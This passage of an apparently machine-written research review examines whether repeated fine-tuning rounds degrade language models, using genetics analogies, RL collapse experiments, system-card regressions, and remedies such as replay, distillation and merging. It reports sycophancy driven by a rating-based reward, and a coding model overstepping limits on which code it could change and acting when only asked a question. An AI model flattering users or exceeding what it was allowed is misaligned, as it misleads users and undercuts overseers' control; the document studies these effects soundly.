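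Within a round, the REINFORCE score peaked at 34% on average and ended at 17%. Lin calculates that 78% of the typical drop happened in a single step. Noise probably exaggerates both figures. Even if a model did not change, the highest of 20 noisy measurements would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, or about nine points if the standard deviation were five points. The measurements do seem noisy, because when Lin restarted training from a supposedly collapsed checkpoint, it initially solved 41% of the problems, more than a checkpoint from earlier in the decline.

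However, noise cannot explain a fall from 81% to almost zero. Lin attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful behaviour the model already has, then narrows its answers to patterns that earned rewards earlier but do not work reliably. This explanation fits better than slow accumulation because the collapse happens within one run, affects the skill that training rewards, and does not get steadily worse from round to round. After 20 more steps, a model restarted from the peak solved 81% of the problems, while one restarted from the collapsed checkpoint solved none. Stopping early and returning to a better checkpoint can therefore limit the damage.

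The evidence for narrowing is indirect, because the experiments did not measure how varied the answers were. Over-optimisation usually means that a score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. Here the score fell, so unstable training may be a better description.

Lin's evidence about other abilities is weak. After training the models on Python problems, Lin tested them on C++ problems and on Python problems written in human languages other than English. Scores on the non-English problems were about zero in every condition, so they could not reveal a decline. Lin does not report the seven-billion-weight model's C++ score before training. Its average was 16% after five rounds and 21% in the four chains with results after ten rounds. A steady loss would have lowered the score between those rounds, but the samples are too small to show a real improvement.

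Lin argues that the linear formula is supported because gains in Python did not carry over to the other tests. But an ability that fails to improve has not necessarily declined. The same four chains averaged only 9% on Python after ten rounds, so the skill the developers were training had become the weaker one. The experiments show that repeated training can ruin performance on the main metric, but they provide little evidence about small defects in untracked properties.

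### Six rounds against one

*ABot-ER* compared a chain of six post-training rounds with a single round. Both began from the same earlier checkpoint and used the same data in the final round, but the chain had five times as much post-training in total. If each round did lasting damage, the chain should have ended up with more damage.

| Test | Single round | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine question-answering tests | 64.44 | 63.98 |
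| Writing a complete plan | 66.34 | 63.52 |
| Interactive household tasks (ALFRED) | 25.00 | 30.00 |
| Interactive household tasks (Habitat) | 48.67 | 51.67 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 60.00 | 60.09 |

The averages are almost identical, so the extra rounds brought no clear overall gain or loss. The six-round model was slightly worse at question-answering and planning and better at interactive tasks, but these differences may be due to chance. The ALFRED test has 300 episodes, so a five-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

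The project's development history supports the same conclusion, although changes in the scoring rules make it less reliable. The fifth development round continued from the fourth, and average scores rose by 0.3 to 3.9 points in all five groups of abilities. In the released model, nine of twelve scores rose between the first and second training stages, and the largest drop was 2.1 points.

Despite its number, the sixth version resumed from the fourth, so it cannot have inherited any damage from the fifth. Its score on one interactive test was 8.7 points higher than the fifth version's, and its planning score was 8.0 points lower, but these differences reflect two separate training runs.

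These results show that several rounds of fine-tuning need not steadily damage the abilities that developers measure. The developers rejected checkpoints whose scores fell too far on any of the twelve tests, and they mixed in data from other tasks to reduce forgetting. Abilities outside the tests had less protection, and the comparison does not show what happened to them.

### Damage that appears a round later

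Even a careful test at the end of a round can miss damage that only later training reveals. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied models trained many times on the same worked solutions, which developers sometimes do when they have few good examples of reasoning.

The experiments used a model with nine billion weights that could already solve about 95% of the mathematics test problems. Sheikh trained adapters for it on its own correct solutions to other problems, so the training taught it no new mathematics. Every version trained on the same number of examples. The first used one solution to each of 579 problems, repeated about eight times. The second used 4,480 solutions once each, and the third repeated the first version's problems equally often but with a new solution each time.

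Each model then trained on material unrelated to mathematics. In the realistic test, it made one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions. Two harsher tests used only 20 training steps but tripled the learning rate. One used the same kind of instructions, and the other used puzzles whose example answers contained no reasoning.

| Earlier training | Accuracy before the next stage | After everyday instructions | After the harsher instruction test | After the puzzle test |
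|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Many solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same few problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

Only the version trained on repeated solutions broke down. The version trained on new solutions had just as few problems in its training data, so the cause was repetition of the same texts. The effect appeared again in two more sets of runs, in a larger model and in a model from another family, but its size varied greatly. In the harsher instruction test, models trained on repeated solutions lost 13 to 61 points more than those trained on each solution once.

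This kind of damage is a problem for any theory in which each round adds its own defects. The three models were equally accurate after the first stage, so choosing the best one by its score could not have removed the fragile one. A developer who tested every checkpoint would see the loss after the instruction training and probably blame the instructions, even though the same instructions did not harm the other two models. The loss depended on both stages together, so neither stage can be assigned a fixed amount of damage to add to a total.

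Sheikh suggests that the adapter's structure explains part of the effect. An adapter changes the model through the product of two small tables of numbers, so the larger the numbers in one table, the more an adjustment to the other changes the model. Repetition made these numbers larger, and later training moved the weights about 1.6 times as far as in the model that had seen each solution once. When Sheikh built the old adapter into the model and trained a new one, the everyday instructions caused no extra loss. The harsher instruction test still caused extra loss, so the adapter's structure cannot be the whole explanation.

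The model had kept its ability to do the mathematics. After the harsher instruction test, five steps of training on worked solutions closed 98% of the gap between the damaged model and the one that had seen each solution once. Twenty steps on reasoning examples with almost no mathematics worked equally well. A click of Muller's ratchet is much harder to undo. If other losses in language models are as easy to reverse as this one, later rounds of fine-tuning may repair many of them by accident.

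### How losses grow

These experiments and Lin's formula suggest three patterns of growth.

| Pattern | Example | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Lin's formula for other abilities | Rounds | Assumed, not observed |
| Steady | Common sense after training with evolution strategies (Abdi and colleagues) | Hundreds of steps | Observed for one ability |
| Levels off | Internal features (Soubki and colleagues) | 3 to 5 steps | Observed, but not known to be harmful |
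| Levels off | Loss of reasoning after repeated solutions (Sheikh) | 20 steps | Observed at the normal learning rate |
| Sudden | Collapse on programming problems (Lin) | A few steps | Observed, but noise exaggerates it |
| Sudden | Loss of search ability (*ACLArena*) | One round | Observed, then partly reversed |

Most of these patterns describe steps within one run, and the pattern over many rounds can be different. Suppose the first round lowers some ability by two points in its first five steps and then does no more harm. If each later round has a new goal and lowers the ability by another two points, ten rounds will lower it by 20 points, and the decline will look linear from one version to the next. If every round has the same goal and the first has already lowered the ability as far as it will go, the other nine will do no further harm.

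Lin's chains are the longest of these experiments, but they mainly track the headline metric. None of the experiments follows a broad set of untracked properties through ten rounds. A direct test could compare the models from rounds five and ten. If an ability has fallen by four points after ten rounds, a steady build-up of defects would mean that about two of those points were lost after round five, while early levelling off would mean that almost none were. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' answers, only about 3,100 questions would be needed for an 80% chance of detecting that two-point difference. The checkpoints in between would also need testing to identify sudden losses, because a single bad round could produce either pattern.

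## Evidence from released models

Millions of people use commercial models for tasks that no test covers, so they notice habits that developers never thought to measure. Companies sometimes investigate users' complaints about these habits and publish what they find.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

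Counting words in real conversations can reveal much smaller changes than a benchmark can. If "goblin" had appeared in one answer in 10,000, a rise of 175% would bring it to 2.75 in 10,000, so fewer than 0.02% of answers would change. In samples of a million answers from before and after the launch, the count would rise from about 100 to 275, a difference of about nine standard errors. In a 1,000-question benchmark, the word would probably not appear in any answer before or after the launch.

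The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That option, called Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

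OpenAI then examined how it had trained this personality by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. These answers may also have been more playful in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the words themselves raised the scores. Replacing the words with plainer ones and scoring the answers again would show whether they did.

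The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet a third of goblin mentions appeared outside it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, though from a much lower starting point without them. Training had apparently strengthened a general tendency to mention goblins.

The habit could also spread through data, because developers can reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

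OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and other creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5's training had begun before anyone knew the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

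Of the five explanations for a defect, a reward that favours the unwanted behaviour fits best. Training rewarded the habit in one setting, and the habit then spread to other settings and into the training data. A single defect grew larger from version to version, rather than many small faults building up.

How the goblin habit reached GPT-5.5 is less certain. The training examples are one likely source, but the faulty reward may still have been in use when training began. If OpenAI started from an earlier model's checkpoint, the habit could also have carried over in the weights. Geneticists often trace ancestry with harmless, conspicuous traits, and goblins would be a good marker of this kind if the habit could have arrived in only one of these ways.

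### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including more recent data and better use of feedback and memory.

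One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own could combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer two points more than a flattering one. A new reward based on ratings gives the flattering answer an extra 1.5 points, and another change gives it one point. With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so training makes it more probable. With both, the flattering answer leads by half a point, so training makes that answer more probable instead. The rewards add up, but the effect of each change on behaviour depends on whether the other is present. Geneticists call this kind of dependence between mutations epistasis.

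OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change may instead have made the model slightly more sycophantic, by too little to notice, and the effects may have added up. Training models with each change alone and with every combination of changes would distinguish the two explanations.

Both possibilities involve changes within one round, which the evidence favours over accumulation across rounds. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If sycophancy had grown evenly over those updates, undoing the last would have removed only a fifth of it, yet OpenAI describes the previous version as noticeably more balanced. Some sycophancy probably existed earlier, since staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI also describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. If every update started this way, damage to the weights in one would not have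 passed to the next, although training examples written by existing models could still have passed on habits.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

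The decision to release the model probably favoured the defect too. Flattery can increase users' approval, which was used both in the training reward and in deciding whether to release the model. In the formula for choosing among candidates, this is a correlation between the score used to choose and an unmeasured harm. Comparing more candidates by the same score would have made a sycophantic winner more likely.

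### Rhymes lost from Llama 2-Chat

An older case is closer to a loss from one round to the next. Meta developed Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, through five successive versions trained with human feedback. It trained the early versions on the largest model's own answers, using a reward model to pick the best answer to each prompt. The third version learned only from the second version's answers.

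By the third version, Llama 2-Chat had overtaken ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety, as measured by Meta's own reward models. But that version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines in poems, an ability Meta was not scoring.

Meta appears to have started each version from the base model. If so, the loss came through the training examples rather than damage that built up in the weights. The second version's winning answers may have included few good rhymes, either by chance or because rhyme added little to the reward model's scores. Meta did not test which of these happened.

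From the fourth version on, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, a form of replay, and found that this fixed the problem. Meta noticed the loss by reading the model's answers and published no figures for the decline or the recovery. The case is good evidence that a round can remove an ability without this showing in the main score, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

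### Regressions between versions

Companies publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety test results at release. Some compare several versions on the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four versions in nine categories of unsafe content, such as harassment and extremism. Each score is the share of difficult prompts to which the model gave no forbidden answer. The table counts the categories in which the score rose or fell.

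| Versions compared | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Fell by at least two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only two categories end below their starting level, despite ten falls between consecutive versions. The number of falls grows with each new version, as it would if decay were accelerating. But three of the four categories that fell between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose again in GPT-5.5, and losses caused by Muller's ratchet would not reverse so easily.

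Some of the drops in score are probably not real. OpenAI says most of the regressions in GPT-5.5 were not statistically significant. It traced the 7.5-point drop in the hate category to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow, so the test was at fault. The extremism score also fell, from 100% to 92.5%. If that category had only 40 prompts, the drop would amount to three failures, and a paired test would give a p-value of 0.25.

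The gains may also be exaggerated, because OpenAI built the test from prompts on which its existing models did badly. Different models fail on partly different prompts, so a later model would tend to score higher on those prompts even if it were no safer overall.

OpenAI compared the faster model GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor using a paired significance test on each category, and found a significant difference in only two, gore and forbidden sexual content.

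How a test scores long answers can also determine whether a model appears to have regressed. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (characters) | 2,904 | 4,222 | 2,645 | 2,275 | 2,313 |
| Score before adjustment | 63.1 | 64.2 | 60.7 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
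| Score after adjustment | 57.7 | 50.9 | 56.8 | 54.0 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 looks slightly better than GPT-5 before adjusting for answer length but 6.8 points worse afterwards, because its answers were 45% longer. The next version recovered most of that loss. Over the whole series, the decline is 4.7 points by one measure and 1.2 by the other.

GPT-5.5 also developed some habits closer to the defects in the invented coding model. OpenAI replayed parts of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and compared what the models did next. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misbehaviour was minor. In other tests, GPT-5.5 was better than earlier versions at avoiding accidental damage to users' work.

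Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes a habit that persisted even though the company knew about it. In conversations about self-harm, earlier models had sometimes suggested substitute behaviours, which is clinically contested advice. Mythos 5 did this more often and suggested a wider range of substitutes. It handled 54% (±14 points) of long test conversations on the subject appropriately, compared with 70% (±13 points) for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. The 16-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a decline, but Anthropic's experts also judged the new model slightly weaker after reading its conversations.

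According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, the habit then became less common, and the score rose to 60%. But when Anthropic tested the models without its usual instructions, the share of harmful requests they handled safely fell from 97.1% to 94.7%, a drop well outside the margin of error. Most of the shortfall relative to Opus 5, another recent Claude model, came from questions about illegal drugs, so one narrow weakness can account for much of a fall in an overall score.

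Some losses may be side effects of a gain. In a test of coding requests, Mythos 5 refused 90% of malicious ones, down from 95% for Mythos Preview, but completed 99.6% of legitimate ones, up from 91%. A greater willingness to help would explain both changes, which would make this a case of pleiotropy. But the test had only 61 prompts of each kind, so the drop in refusals amounts to about three prompts. Opus 4.8 completed 95% of the legitimate requests and refused as many malicious ones as Mythos Preview, so the trade-off is not strict.

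A new model can also improve in one part of safety and get worse in another. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also acknowledged that the new model's written reasoning was harder to monitor.

### Limits of these records

Companies can report only the defects they notice. If a new version had 20 defects and each had a one-in-ten chance of being noticed, the public record would list about two. Goblins are much easier to spot than slightly worse Portuguese spelling. Better testing would also increase the number of reported defects even if the true number stayed the same. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

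Most entries in system cards concern properties that companies already measure, and many of these can block a release. Such properties are under selection, so they are a poor guide to properties that companies do not track. However, a published property can still have little effect on which model is chosen. In 2025, OpenAI explained that it used tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress, not to block launches.

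Whether a model seems to have regressed or improved also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. In Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

Comparing figures from different system cards can suggest changes that never happened. In June, Anthropic gave Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, a score of 98.5% for handling harmful requests safely on its website. In September, after updates to the evaluation, the same model scored 99.5%. Fable 5.1 also scored 99.5%, which is one point above Fable 5's June score but equal to its September score.

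Successive versions also differ in many ways at once. The blogger thezvi notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on a test of finding information in long texts, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. The older model apparently achieved its score with a very large allowance for reasoning, which the new one did not support, so much of the drop may not come from changes to the weights.

Instructions can hide a defect that remains in the weights. Mythos 5.1 handled 94.7% of harmful requests safely without Anthropic's standing instructions and 99.5% with the instructions used on the company's website. The Codex rule against goblins works the same way. Users of the finished product may not see the defect, but a company that builds its own product on the same model can still encounter it.

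For the theories of accumulation, the most serious gap in the evidence is the lack of a public record of which models descend from which. Anthropic discloses that it trained Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 partly on text from other models, but the system cards do not identify those models. Outsiders also cannot tell from a version number whether training continued from the previous checkpoint or restarted from a base model. Without knowing how many rounds separate two releases, they cannot convert a count of regressions into a rate per round.

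## Ways models escape the clonal pattern: rollback, replay and merging

Repairing a defect tests whether the model's gain depended on it, as it would under pleiotropy. Repair also tests for Muller's ratchet, whose damage should be hard to undo. A successful repair does not show how the defect arose, because drift, relaxed selection and hitchhiking can all leave damage that developers can remove without losing the gain.

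### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint undoes every later change, including defects that nobody has noticed. But it can't remove those defects without also discarding the improvements made since that checkpoint.

Suppose the coding model stopped keeping to word limits in its fourth round, and someone notices after the tenth. Going back to the third version would undo seven rounds, or about 13 of the 19 points gained if every round contributed equally. If the defect persisted once it appeared, engineers could find the round that introduced it in at most four tests, by testing a version near the middle, ruling out half of the history, and repeating.

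Rollback helps only after someone notices the defect. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o after three days because its flattery was obvious, but it started training GPT-5.5 before anyone knew where the goblins came from. Developers might never notice a smaller defect, such as slightly worse Portuguese.

Lin restarted the collapsed programming run from three stored checkpoints, which is a direct test of rollback. The table gives the results of 20 further steps from each.

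| Starting checkpoint | Score at the start | Average over the 20 steps | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 50 (peak) | 63% | 27% | 81% |
| Step 100 (declining) | 31% | 31% | 77% |
| Step 150 (collapsed) | 41% | 24% | 0% |

The final scores are weak evidence that the choice of checkpoint is decisive, because scores swing so much within a run and each row is a single run. The averages differ by only seven points, and the declining checkpoint recovered almost as well as the peak.

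Lin also tried early stopping in the chains of ten rounds. Each round started from the previous round's best checkpoint, and its length depended on how soon the previous round had peaked. The table shows the average score at the end of the chains.

| Method and model size | Without early stopping | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, 3 billion weights | 4.9% (5 chains) | 8.2% (5 chains) |
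| REINFORCE, 7 billion weights | 11.8% (5 chains) | 22.2% (3 chains) |
| GRPO, 7 billion weights | 20.7% (5 chains) | 17.0% (3 chains) |

With GRPO, early stopping improved two of the three chains by about three points each. The other chain still solved about a third of the problems after nine rounds, but none after the tenth. The larger model had solved about 25% before this training, so returning to the first checkpoint would have beaten every average in the table.

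Continuing from the best checkpoint of each round, without shortening the rounds, gave even less consistent results. One chain of ten rounds ended at 25.9%, but chains of three rounds ended at 0.4% on average, compared with 24.2% for ordinary training. Noise had probably made some of those checkpoints look better than they were. Early stopping also relies on the headline metric, so it protects untracked properties only as far as shorter training does less damage.

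### Replaying old examples

Replay lets developers keep the gains. Gilestro used it in three lineages of small language models over six generations. In each generation, every lineage trained on 300 examples of a new skill, such as answering science questions, and 150 examples of skills it had learned before. Each model started from its parent's adapter, so it could inherit damage in the weights.

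In the lineages that never merged, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly over five further rounds of training, from 85% to 88%, even though these lineages were clonal and passed through a single set of weights in every generation. Gilestro used replay in every version of the experiment, so the result does not show how much the models would have forgotten without it. The tests also covered only the six taught skills.

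In genetic terms, replay restores purifying selection, because a change that damages an old skill now raises the training error. Replay protects only what the examples cover, but developers can widen that coverage by including general text from the first stage of training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that this greatly reduces forgetting, and that the model can generate approximate samples of such text if the original is unavailable. It also finds that forgetting can't be reduced below a certain level, because a model of a given size can hold only so much. A model that loses something for lack of room would not be able to make the new gain without that loss, though a larger model might.

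### Are forgotten abilities really gone?

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a model mastered one task and then trained on another. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, but a recovery procedure applied at that point restored it to nearly 100%. By the end of the second task, accuracy on the first was only about 20%, but the procedure could still raise it to 96%, so most of the apparent loss was recoverable.

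Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, describe losses that reversed without any repair. As a model learned new facts, its recall of old ones collapsed, recovered while it was still training only on new facts, and then declined permanently. They attribute the collapse to a shift shared by the new facts, which blocks access to many old facts at once. Removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts in a pretrained model. The permanent decline was slower and affected facts individually.

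Sheikh's models, which recovered their mathematical ability after five training steps, fit the same description. Counting defects during such a collapse would give a high total, but most of the defects would share one cause and might disappear in the next round.

The slow, permanent part is more likely to accumulate. If every round made 4% of the remaining old knowledge unrecoverable, about 66% would be left after ten rounds. This is only an illustration, since the experiment covered one change of task. To measure this loss, researchers would have to try to recover the old knowledge after every round and count only what did not return.

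### Earlier versions as teachers

Developers can use a stored checkpoint to repair a later model without going back to it. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). In the on-policy form, the student writes an answer, and training compares how probable each model considers every token, meaning a word or part of a word. The adjustment depends on

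ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the teacher's probability for the token and *q* is the student's. If the teacher gives a token 40% and the student gives it 10%, the result is 1.39 and training makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it 2.5%, the result is −1.39 and training makes it less probable.

*GLM-5* (2026) warns that training for one goal after another can cause "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities. The last stage of GLM-5's training therefore used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, with prompts from those stages. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". The newer *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also describes a distillation stage with several specialised teachers for Super, but not for Lightning.

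*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives figures for a similar stage midway through training. Reinforcement learning tended to shorten the model's reasoning, which could harm its mathematics, so the mathematics teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning. In a test that used only mathematics, 30 steps of distillation raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 89.9 to 92.0, the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0 in 25 steps. The competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.1 points is less than one problem.

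The score on difficult user requests rose much more, from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while ordinary training on human preferences reached 80.7 after 160 steps. But the teacher for this skill was a separate branch that had already trained on human preferences. The student was therefore learning from a related model, which is closer to recombination than to recovering a lost ability.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) measures recovery more directly. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned logic, mathematics, coding, safety and instruction-following in turn, each from its own expert teacher. In the end, its average score on 14 benchmarks was 6.2 points lower than that of a model that learned from all five experts at once. The next table shows how much of this gap each remedy closed.

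| Remedy | Models the developers must keep | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, with a fixed total shared among the earlier skills | The previous version | 3.8 |
| Replay, with seven steps for each earlier skill in each stage | The previous version | 5.8 |
| One recovery stage at the end | The final checkpoint of every stage | 5.9 |

In the replay runs, the previous version of the model was the teacher for all the earlier skills. Any error it had picked up could therefore pass to its successor, as in a clonal lineage. Even so, replay with enough steps did as well as exact copies of every stage. Five stages may be too few for copying errors to matter.

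More replay lowered the score on the newest skill, and the recovery stage usually did too. The total number of replay steps also grows faster than the number of stages, because each new stage has more skills to protect. At seven steps per earlier skill, five stages need 70 replay steps, ten need 315 and twenty need 1,330.

Distillation may repair defects that nobody has identified. Qiu cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on a company's internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. The developers then distilled from the earlier model, using prompts unrelated to the documents, and the score rose to 83. If this works for other abilities, developers could recover some losses without testing for each one.

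Distillation can preserve a model's general abilities much better than rewards. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) compares the two methods on a model trained for web search. The model scored 46.9% on a test of logical reasoning with distillation and 36.3% with reward training alone. A reward judges an answer only as a whole, while distillation provides a correction from a teacher model at every token.

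### Removing part of an update

Geneticists separate driver mutations from passenger mutations by crossing evolved yeast with its ancestor. Developers can do something similar by undoing part of a fine-tuning update and testing whether the gain remains.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, treat an update as a mixture of useful structure and random noise. A model stores its weights in large tables, and any change to a table is a sum of separate patterns of different strengths. If a change were pure noise, every pattern's strength would fall below a limit that depends only on the noise level and the shape of the table. Abro and Tahir keep the patterns above a slightly higher threshold and undo the rest. In one table, they kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. The method needs only the weights from before and after the update, without further training or a list of damaged abilities.

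They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 comparisons with the original models, 30 showed a drop of at least three points and 55 showed a gain of at least three. The worst drop was in school mathematics, where the score of a model fine-tuned on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. Removing the weaker patterns recovered 88% of the lost points, which implies a score of about 82%.

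| Method | Damage avoided or undone | Unplanned gains kept | Score kept on the fine-tuned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest patterns | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Average the weights with the original model | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Train only an adapter | 85.8% | 4.7% | 94.9% |

Most of the damage could therefore be removed while keeping most of the gain, which is strong evidence that pleiotropy was not the main cause of the damage in these models. The last column slightly overstates the repair's success because it gives the share of the fine-tuned score that was kept, not the share of the improvement. If fine-tuning had raised a score from 60% to 70%, keeping 97.3% of 70% would leave 68.1%, or about four-fifths of the gain. The repair also caused some new damage. On six of the 41 benchmarks that fine-tuning had left almost unchanged, the repaired model scored at least three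 points below the original.

Simple averaging with the original model undid nearly as much damage, so these results don't depend on the theory of random noise. If that theory is right, the damage resembles mutation accumulation, because training does not select against noise that does not affect its objective.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) studies how a newly learned text spills over into unrelated answers, much as the goblins did. Undoing the largest 8% of the changes to individual weights left the model's memory of the text intact and cut the spillover by about 70% in one model and 50% in another. Abro and Tahir, by contrast, kept the strongest patterns. A pattern can extend across a whole table without changing any single weight much, so both results can be right, but they do not support a single rule for finding harmful changes.

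Developers can also limit in advance what an update can change. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives more detail on the model whose competition mathematics score fell by about half when training adjusted all its weights. Over four seeds, the score averaged 46.7% after training only an adapter and 47.5% after distillation, both close to the original 45.8%. Verma suggests that the adapter protected the skill because it could not alter the layers that read and write words. But the adapter trained for only 100 steps and the full model for 200, so the comparison does not isolate the adapter's effect. Abro and Tahir's adapters, which trained on the same tasks as their full models, also avoided most of the damage but missed nearly all the unplanned gains.

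*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a stricter limit, in which training can only set weights to zero. Deleting fewer than one weight in 2,000 improved the models on the new task and kept their accuracy on earlier tasks within one point of the original. Two other methods, one that adjusted a similarly small share of the weights and one that trained adapters, lost up to 5.4 points on earlier tasks, so changing few weights was not enough to prevent forgetting.

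### Merging as recombination

Merging can repair damage when two models have lost different things. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers from a common ancestor, each on classes the other lacked. Each model forgot the other's classes and scored about 50% alone, but the merged model scored 95.5%. In language models, merging three specialists gave 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the best specialist. Recombination should have this effect as long as one parent keeps an intact copy of what the other lost.

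Repeated merging had the opposite effect in the six-generation population.

| Policy | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 79% |
| Merge in the early generations, then stop | 79% |
| Merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge with another lineage in every generation | 27% |

Lineages that had to merge with a contemporary kept up with the others for three generations, but then their accuracy fell from 65% to 27%. Replay did not prevent this, and even on skills they had learned, their accuracy fell to 24%.

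Part of the problem is that merging usually averages weights, while organisms inherit whole genes. If only one parent has a useful change, averaging halves its strength. On hard tasks, Gilestro's merged specialists did no better than the best single specialist (41%). Sending each question to the right specialist instead of merging them scored 50%.

Conflicting habits cause more damage. One lineage may have learned to answer questions with two options by writing "yes" or "no", and another by writing "1" or "2". A merged model cannot follow both conventions on the same question, so it must fail by at least one parent's standard. Similarly, genes that work well in their own genomes can work badly together. An ancestor shares its descendant's conventions and lacks only what the descendant has learned since, which may explain why it was a better merging partner than a contemporary.

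Conflict between skills does not explain when the collapse began. Gilestro delayed the two conflicting skills until the last two generations, but accuracy started to collapse in the fourth generation, before those skills were added. The cause may be the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held, which increased together.

Testing each merge avoids the worst outcomes. In the lineages where merges could be refused, 44% of proposed merges were rejected in the first generation and all of them in the last. But the test covered only the six taught skills, so a merge could pass it and still damage something else. Qiu's results include a possible example. Merging after each stage, with a method that reconciles conflicting changes, produced a model that gave safe answers to only 19.6% of a set of harmful requests. Using the same method to merge all five experts at the end produced a model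 that beat every trained model by more than three points. Those experts all differed only slightly from the same starting model, which is the best situation for merging.

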